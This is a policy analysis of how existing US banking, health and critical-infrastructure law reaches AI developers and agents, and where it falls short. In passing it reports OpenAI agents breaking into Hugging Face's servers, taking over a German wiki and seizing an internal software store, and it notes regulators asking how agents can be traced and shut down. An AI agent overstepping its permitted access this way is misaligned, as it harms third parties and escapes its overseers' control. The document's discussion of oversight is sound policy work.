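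In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that neither the President nor the commission has that power. Its basic point is strong. Although the Constitution gives priority to federal law, a presidential order can't displace a state statute unless Congress has authorized it. An agency's regulations sometimes can, but a policy statement has much less legal force.

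Political pressure can still weaken state AI laws without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on xAI's and the Justice Department's suits against the original. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

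## Rules that work through banks, hospitals and infrastructure law

Congress has passed no safety statute for AI developers, but federal agencies already supervise the banks and hospitals that use their models. An agency can set conditions for the institution and reach the developer as its supplier. This approach needs little new law, but it covers only the models that an institution uses itself. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital's regulator has no authority over the model's developer, because the developer isn't the hospital's supplier.

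### Examining a bank's suppliers

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine certain work that outside firms do for a bank, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act lists jobs such as sorting checks and posting interest, then adds "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions." If a community bank rents its account software from a specialist firm that uses a developer's frontier model to flag suspicious payments, the flagging probably fits that description, but a chatbot that helps the bank's staff write advertisements probably doesn't.

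The software firm clearly falls under the Act. The developer has no contract with the bank, but the Act covers work that a bank has others perform "by contract or otherwise," so regulators could argue that the Act covers the developer too. A court might disagree, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Regulators would have a stronger case if a large bank bought the screening service directly from the developer.

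Regulators have used this power on technology companies before. In 2013, after Hurricane Sandy disrupted a processing center in New Jersey, federal agencies required Jack Henry, a large supplier of bank software, to improve its disaster recovery. In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data center in Virginia. Examiners could ask an AI developer who can see the banks' data, how much notice banks get before a model changes, and what would replace the service if it failed.

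Bank examiners could not ask about the developer's work outside its services to banks. OpenAI's agents were not working for a bank when they broke into Hugging Face, so examiners would have had no clear right to inspect the sandboxes. The Act also gives them no power to test a new model before its release.

A 2022 rule also requires a supplier to tell its bank customers as soon as possible if an incident disrupts a service covered by the Act for four hours or more. A bank must tell its own regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours. A developer that screens payments would probably have to report a day-long outage, but it would not have to report an agent that misbehaved in its research division without interrupting any bank's service.

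Credit unions are a known gap. Their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, had a similar power over suppliers for a few years around 2000, when officials feared that old software would misread the date, but the power lapsed at the end of 2001. Its examiners can now question a credit union about its supplier but can't inspect the supplier without its consent.

European law is more direct. Since 2025 the European Union's financial authorities have been able to designate a technology company as critical to the financial system and inspect the company itself. A company that refuses to cooperate can owe a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for up to six months. The first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

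### What the guidance asks of banks

In June 2023, American regulators issued joint guidance on how banks should manage their suppliers. A bank should investigate a supplier before signing a contract, negotiate rights to information and audits, monitor the supplier's performance, and plan how it would leave. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but examiners refer to it when they judge how well a bank manages its risks.

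This works when the bank has bargaining power. JPMorgan Chase can demand notice of every model update and may get it. A bank with 60 employees normally accepts its software firm's standard contract, and the software firm accepts the model developer's. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acknowledged the problem in November 2025, when it asked community banks what obstacles they face with their main software suppliers and what it could do about them (*US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Announces Additional Actions*, 2025).

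Banks also follow guidance on the models they use to estimate risks, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026, about ten days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers testing, independent checks and products bought from outside firms. It leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

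The one document specifically about banks' models excluded the models that worried the Treasury that month. The agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of generative AI and agents "in the near future." According to the law firm Orrick (2026), a government report from the spring repeated the promise and suggested that banks' answers could shape what examiners expect.

### The attorneys general's letter and the missing agents

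On September 24 a group of 26 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, published a letter asking Congress to regulate AI immediately. They represented 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, though ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) counted 23 states. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security," according to Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

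The attorneys general built their case on the Hugging Face breach. They accused OpenAI of playing it down, and of disclosing its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after reporters found out about it. Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026) reports that they argued the agents' actions would have been a crime if a person had committed them. None of the incidents in these accounts of the letter involved a bank, so the warning about the financial system was a prediction.

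They asked for federal oversight of safety tests, led by experts and using uniform benchmarks, and for government investigations of AI incidents with public findings. They also wanted the companies' safety staff to be protected from pressure to make a profit. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, also stresses that Congress must not displace state AI rules and that state attorneys general must have full authority to enforce the federal ones.

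The group was barely bipartisan. Connecticut Daily Intel names one Republican signer, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa had told Sam Altman to preserve OpenAI's records and halt some high-risk cyber tests, and Drummond also signed that letter. These Republicans were willing to confront a developer, but most of them did not join the call for federal legislation.

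*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), an article on the September letter, observed that federal banking agencies had spent the year putting AI agents outside their guidance. That was a fair description of the April document but less true of what examiners were doing. Reuters reported in October that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they placed on agents, whether they could trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. The regulators also asked about Chinese-made models, according to the Reuters story, which Khaleej Times carried as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The story's sources were anonymous, and all three agencies declined to comment.

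State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. On September 16 their umbrella group also published a guide for examining banks' use of AI. It begins with eight questions about how much AI an institution uses, including AI inside its suppliers' products, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework*. A small bank that doesn't know which model its fraud software runs on would have trouble answering them. Examiners then look for an up-to-date inventory of every AI tool and a named person responsible for each.

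### The OCC's November framework

The OCC closed much of the gap on November 4 with a framework for examiners, which it announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Under an executive order from September, the administration now uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence (Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026)).

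The framework sorts each use of AI into one of four tiers according to the harm a failure could do and how freely the system acts. The tiers range from Tier 1, for systems that act largely on their own and can affect customers or the bank's finances, to Tier 4, for tools that a person fully controls and that never touch customers' data. The model's sophistication matters much less, so a simple program that can send payments may need tighter controls than a frontier model that only drafts memos for staff.

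The OCC also wants human reviewers to have the knowledge, time and authority to stop the system, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. If an agent recommends releasing 2,000 blocked payments a day and one employee approves them in an eight-hour shift, she has 14.4 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the customer's record. An examiner could reasonably conclude that the agent is making the decisions.

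Much of the framework concerns suppliers. Examiners may ask whether a contract settles who pays when an AI tool causes harm, and whether the supplier must warn the bank before changing how its AI works, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). The bank answers to its regulator even for a model that is part of another firm's product and was made by a company the bank has never dealt with. In the example above, the community bank would be responsible for the developer's model, but the developer would owe the bank only what it had promised the software firm.

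Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes that the framework adds no enforceable requirements. Most of the framework's suggestions are things a bank "may" do. An examiner who finds a bank using an AI agent with no off switch would have to rely on older law, such as the general ban on unsafe banking practices.

The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, which are about a fifth of all banks but hold roughly two-thirds of the industry's assets and include JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Wells Fargo. For the rest, examiners have the state guide and the older federal guidance. New York's banking regulator opened an inquiry into AI agents in consumer finance on December 3 and signaled that new safeguards might follow (Hill (2026), in *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance*).

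### A separate bill on banks' investments

The AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, concerns banks' financial exposure to AI companies. If a bank lends $2 billion to a company that builds data centers and the company can't repay, the bank loses money even if every model in the buildings worked perfectly. Such losses could weaken many banks at once, but they are a separate risk from attacks on a bank's payment system, and disclosing the bank's loans wouldn't make those attacks harder.

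### Contractors that handle patient records

Health law has no equivalent of the Bank Service Company Act. The closest law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patients' information. A contractor that handles patient records for a hospital, called a "business associate," must sign a contract with the hospital, assess its own security risks, protect the records and report breaches. Its subcontractors have the same duties, and since 2013 the health department has been able to fine contractors and subcontractors directly.

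HIPAA's rules for business associates cover AI developers more surely than the banking statute does. If a hospital's record software sends doctors' notes to a developer's computers, both the software supplier and the developer are business associates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer the contracts HIPAA requires for some of their services. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot without such a contract, the hospital may be in violation, while the developer may have no duties under HIPAA.

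HIPAA's security rule protects the confidentiality, accuracy and availability of patient records, so a developer that lost or leaked them could face penalties. The rule doesn't regulate how a model reasons or what else it can do. In the earlier case of the patient whose chart summary left out her blood thinner, the developer probably would not have broken the rule, even though she had a brain hemorrhage, because the original record was intact and nobody had leaked it.

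The rule is also vague about precautions. It requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards but does not name multi-factor authentication, the second login check that Change Healthcare's portal lacked in 2024. In January 2025 the health department proposed a stricter version that would require multi-factor authentication, encryption and a plan to restore critical systems within 72 hours. Contractors would have to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and hospital groups objected. The stricter version was still a proposal at the start of 2026.

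### Medical devices and hospital security

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, as with a program that looks for tumors in scans. Since 2016, the law has excluded much of the software that stores records, and software that gives a doctor recommendations if the doctor can check the reasons behind them. The supplier of the chart-summary tool would argue that any doctor can open the full chart, so the FDA would probably never review the tool.

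When a product counts as a device, the FDA deals with the company that makes the finished product. A developer that sells a general-purpose model doesn't usually intend it for diagnosis, and the agency's manufacturing rules generally exempt suppliers of components. The device maker is responsible for the model inside, which gives it a reason to insist on a version that doesn't change. A significant change could require a new FDA review unless the agency had already approved a plan for such changes.

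Congress added cybersecurity requirements to medical device law in December 2022. Makers of new devices that connect to the internet must show the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws, supply patches, and list the software components. This would help with the wave of patches that AI-assisted discovery of flaws is expected to cause. But the requirement applies only to devices submitted for review since March 2023, so a scanner that a hospital bought in 2015 can stay in use for years with software nobody has to update.

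No federal rule comparable to bank supervision covers a hospital's security as a whole. Hospitals that take Medicare patients must have an emergency plan and practice it, but Medicare's conditions set no minimum for security measures such as login checks or monitoring. The federal health department published voluntary security goals in January 2024. New York has required its general hospitals to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state within 72 hours since October 2024, and to run a full cybersecurity program since October 2025.

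A 2022 federal law will require hospitals and other critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency finalizes the rule. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and postponed the rule to 2026. The proposed rule would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds and the small rural ones that Medicare classes as critical access hospitals. Reports would include information about the victim, but would identify the AI model the attacker used only if the hospital knew it.

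A good reason not to simply copy bank supervision for hospitals is that many rural hospitals lose money, and a fine for missing a security standard would leave them with less to spend on meeting it. A mandatory standard would probably need federal funding to work, and the duty would still fall on the hospital rather than the AI developer.

### Declaring AI critical infrastructure

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that wants resident examiners at AI companies, asked the government to use existing law in a different way, by designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure alongside the present sixteen sectors. ARI defines the sector to include developers, frontier models, data centers and specialized hardware, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). ARI argues that so many public and private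 services already depend on AI that one attack on a developer or data center could spread to several industries.

Designation sounds like regulation but triggers only a few things:

- The sector gets a lead agency, which must assess its risks, share information about threats and help companies respond to attacks.
- The companies get a recognized way of coordinating with the government and a stronger claim to federal services such as security assessments.
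- Companies in the sector could have to report serious attacks on their own systems to CISA, because the 2022 reporting law applies to designated sectors.

A critical infrastructure designation doesn't require an AI developer to test a model, publish a safety plan, obtain a license or meet a security standard. In January 2017, the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. States then received federal advice and security scans, but they kept control of elections and had no new federal standards to meet.

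Even the reporting duty might add little. Many AI companies probably already belong to the information technology sector, and the law requires reports from the victim of an attack. Hugging Face would have had to report the July breach if the rule covered a company of its size. OpenAI might have had to report that agents took control of its internal software store, but not that its agents had broken into somebody else's servers.

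ARI wants CISA to lead the new sector. CISA already leads the information technology sector and knows the others, but the Commerce Department tests models and the Treasury runs the software-flaw clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409. SC Media mentions likely friction between the agencies. The lead agency would also need to judge whether a model itself is dangerous, as well as whether someone can break into the company. CISA's experience is mostly with break-ins.

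The administration doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the proposal. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the lighter approach of calling for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and officials would share information about threats to AI systems. That would provide some of the benefits of designation without naming a new sector.

One objection to ARI's idea is that it would protect developers more than it would bind them. The government would spend money defending some of the richest companies in the world. Information that companies voluntarily give the government about critical infrastructure already gets special protection, including an exemption from public-records requests and limits on its use in lawsuits. Designation would make that protection easier for developers to claim, so a hospital that was harmed might find it harder to obtain evidence.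 A developer could also use the designation to fight a shutdown order. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write their rules, and a designated developer could argue that its model was part of that infrastructure.

The objection is right about the duties but understates the value of the protection. If spies steal a model's weights, hospitals lose the benefit of the developer's safeguards, so a federal team that helped prevent the theft would also help hospitals. Designation would make sense as an addition to rules for developers, but if it replaced those rules, developers would be almost as free as they are now.

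### Help for small institutions under Executive Order 14409

The June executive order is better known for voluntary testing, but its second section deals with defense. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get security tools and, "where appropriate," covered frontier models. The order also directed the budget office to look for existing grant money for AI that detects software flaws, and the federal personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days.

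Community bankers had complained that large banks got early access to Claude Mythos while they did not. Rebeca Romero Rainey, who leads the Independent Community Bankers of America, thanked the administration for recognizing community banks as critical infrastructure, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Trump's order also created a voluntary clearinghouse for AI threats, which her group had requested.

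The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with the National Security Agency, CISA and willing companies. The rough plan is for several companies to use AI models to search widely used software for flaws, while the clearinghouse keeps them from all searching the same program. The clearinghouse is then supposed to check whether each reported flaw is real, decide which are most urgent, and help get patches to the organizations that need them.

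The clearinghouse's ranking of flaws may be what helps a small hospital most. In the earlier example, a hospital can install 20 patches a month while 30 arrive. The clearinghouse can't raise that limit, but if it identifies the worst flaws correctly, the ten patches left over each month will be the ones that matter least. Direct access to a frontier model would help the hospital less, because its two or three technicians would have to interpret the findings and can't rewrite a supplier's software.

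A central list of unpatched flaws is also valuable to an attacker. In late November the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, took some of its systems offline after an intruder got into them, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The article does not connect the intrusion to the clearinghouse, but Treasury leads the clearinghouse.

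The order does not require a public progress report, so outsiders can't easily tell how many rural hospitals or community banks have received a tool, or whether any has used a covered model. CISA's published guidance, including its November advice on ARTEX, is free to everyone, but institutions have to carry it out themselves. A fair test of the program would be how many small institutions have had their flaws fixed.

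### CISA's staff and budget

The order gave CISA more to do after the agency had shrunk. Layoffs, buyouts and resignations reduced its staff from roughly 3,400 when Trump returned to office in January 2025 to roughly 2,400 by the end of that year. The administration's fiscal year 2026 budget request asked Congress to cut about $495 million from the agency, which had been spending nearly $2.9 billion a year. In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding a long-running center that gave state and local governments security monitoring and threat alerts and that many public utilities and hospitals had used.

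The order provides no money and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations." If CISA assigned 100 advisers to small institutions and each helped one institution a week, they would reach 5,000 in 50 weeks. At that rate, they could help all of the country's roughly 1,800 rural hospitals and 3,900 community banks in a little over a year. The roughly 50,000 community water systems would take another ten years.

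Those figures are a reason to help many institutions at once, through the clearinghouse or through the few firms that supply most community banks and rural hospitals. Even this approach needs specialists who could earn far more at an AI company. Representative Josh Gottheimer paired his testing bill in November with a push for more CISA resources, according to MeriTalk. Congress could increase the agency's funding even if it agreed on nothing else about AI.

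### Whether existing authority is enough

When Senate talks on a safety bill stalled in September, Trump said the government's existing powers were adequate. Other officials have taken a similar position. FedScoop reported that Rebekah Jurata, the Treasury nominee whom senators questioned about rogue agents, promised to work within the "existing legal framework."

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Bank regulators can already order a bank to switch off an AI agent, and a 1962 law lets them inspect many of the banks' suppliers. In June, the government used export controls on Anthropic's models, which showed that it can take a frontier model off the market without a new statute.

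But the answer depends on the kind of failure. The six cases below are invented, and they leave out ordinary lawsuits, which are possible in all of them.

| Event | Existing federal rules | What they require of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's own agent sends wages to the wrong accounts | Bank supervision | Possibly to let regulators examine its service |
| A developer's outage stops payment screening for a day | Bank supervision; the 2022 notice rule | To notify its bank customers, if the 1962 Act covers the service |
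| A developer leaks patients' notes | HIPAA | To protect the notes and report the leak |
| A model leaves a drug out of a chart summary | Medicare conditions for the hospital; device rules only in some cases | Usually nothing |
| A criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital | Hacking laws against the criminal; HIPAA for the hospital | Nothing |
| A developer's agent breaks into a hospital during a test | HIPAA, if it exposed patient records | Nothing specific |

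Existing law therefore works best when the institution has chosen to use the model and knows that it has. Bank supervision covers that situation fairly completely, though regulators have decided not to make their newest guidance enforceable. In hospitals, existing law protects information well but patients' treatment much less. In the last two cases, the institution never bought the model, and the law places duties only on the criminal or the victim.

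Export controls and other emergency powers are strong but badly suited to those cases, though Trump's defenders could argue that they cover them. They give officials no routine right to test a model, inspect a sandbox or be told about a loss of control, so the government would have to learn of the danger some other way before it could act.

Even agencies with clear authority may choose not to use it. At a hearing in early December, Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, questioned whether the administration's financial regulators were taking cyber threats seriously. She told them, "Come January, things will change here." With a Democratic majority she is likely to chair the committee, which can call the regulators back and ask what they have required of banks' AI suppliers.
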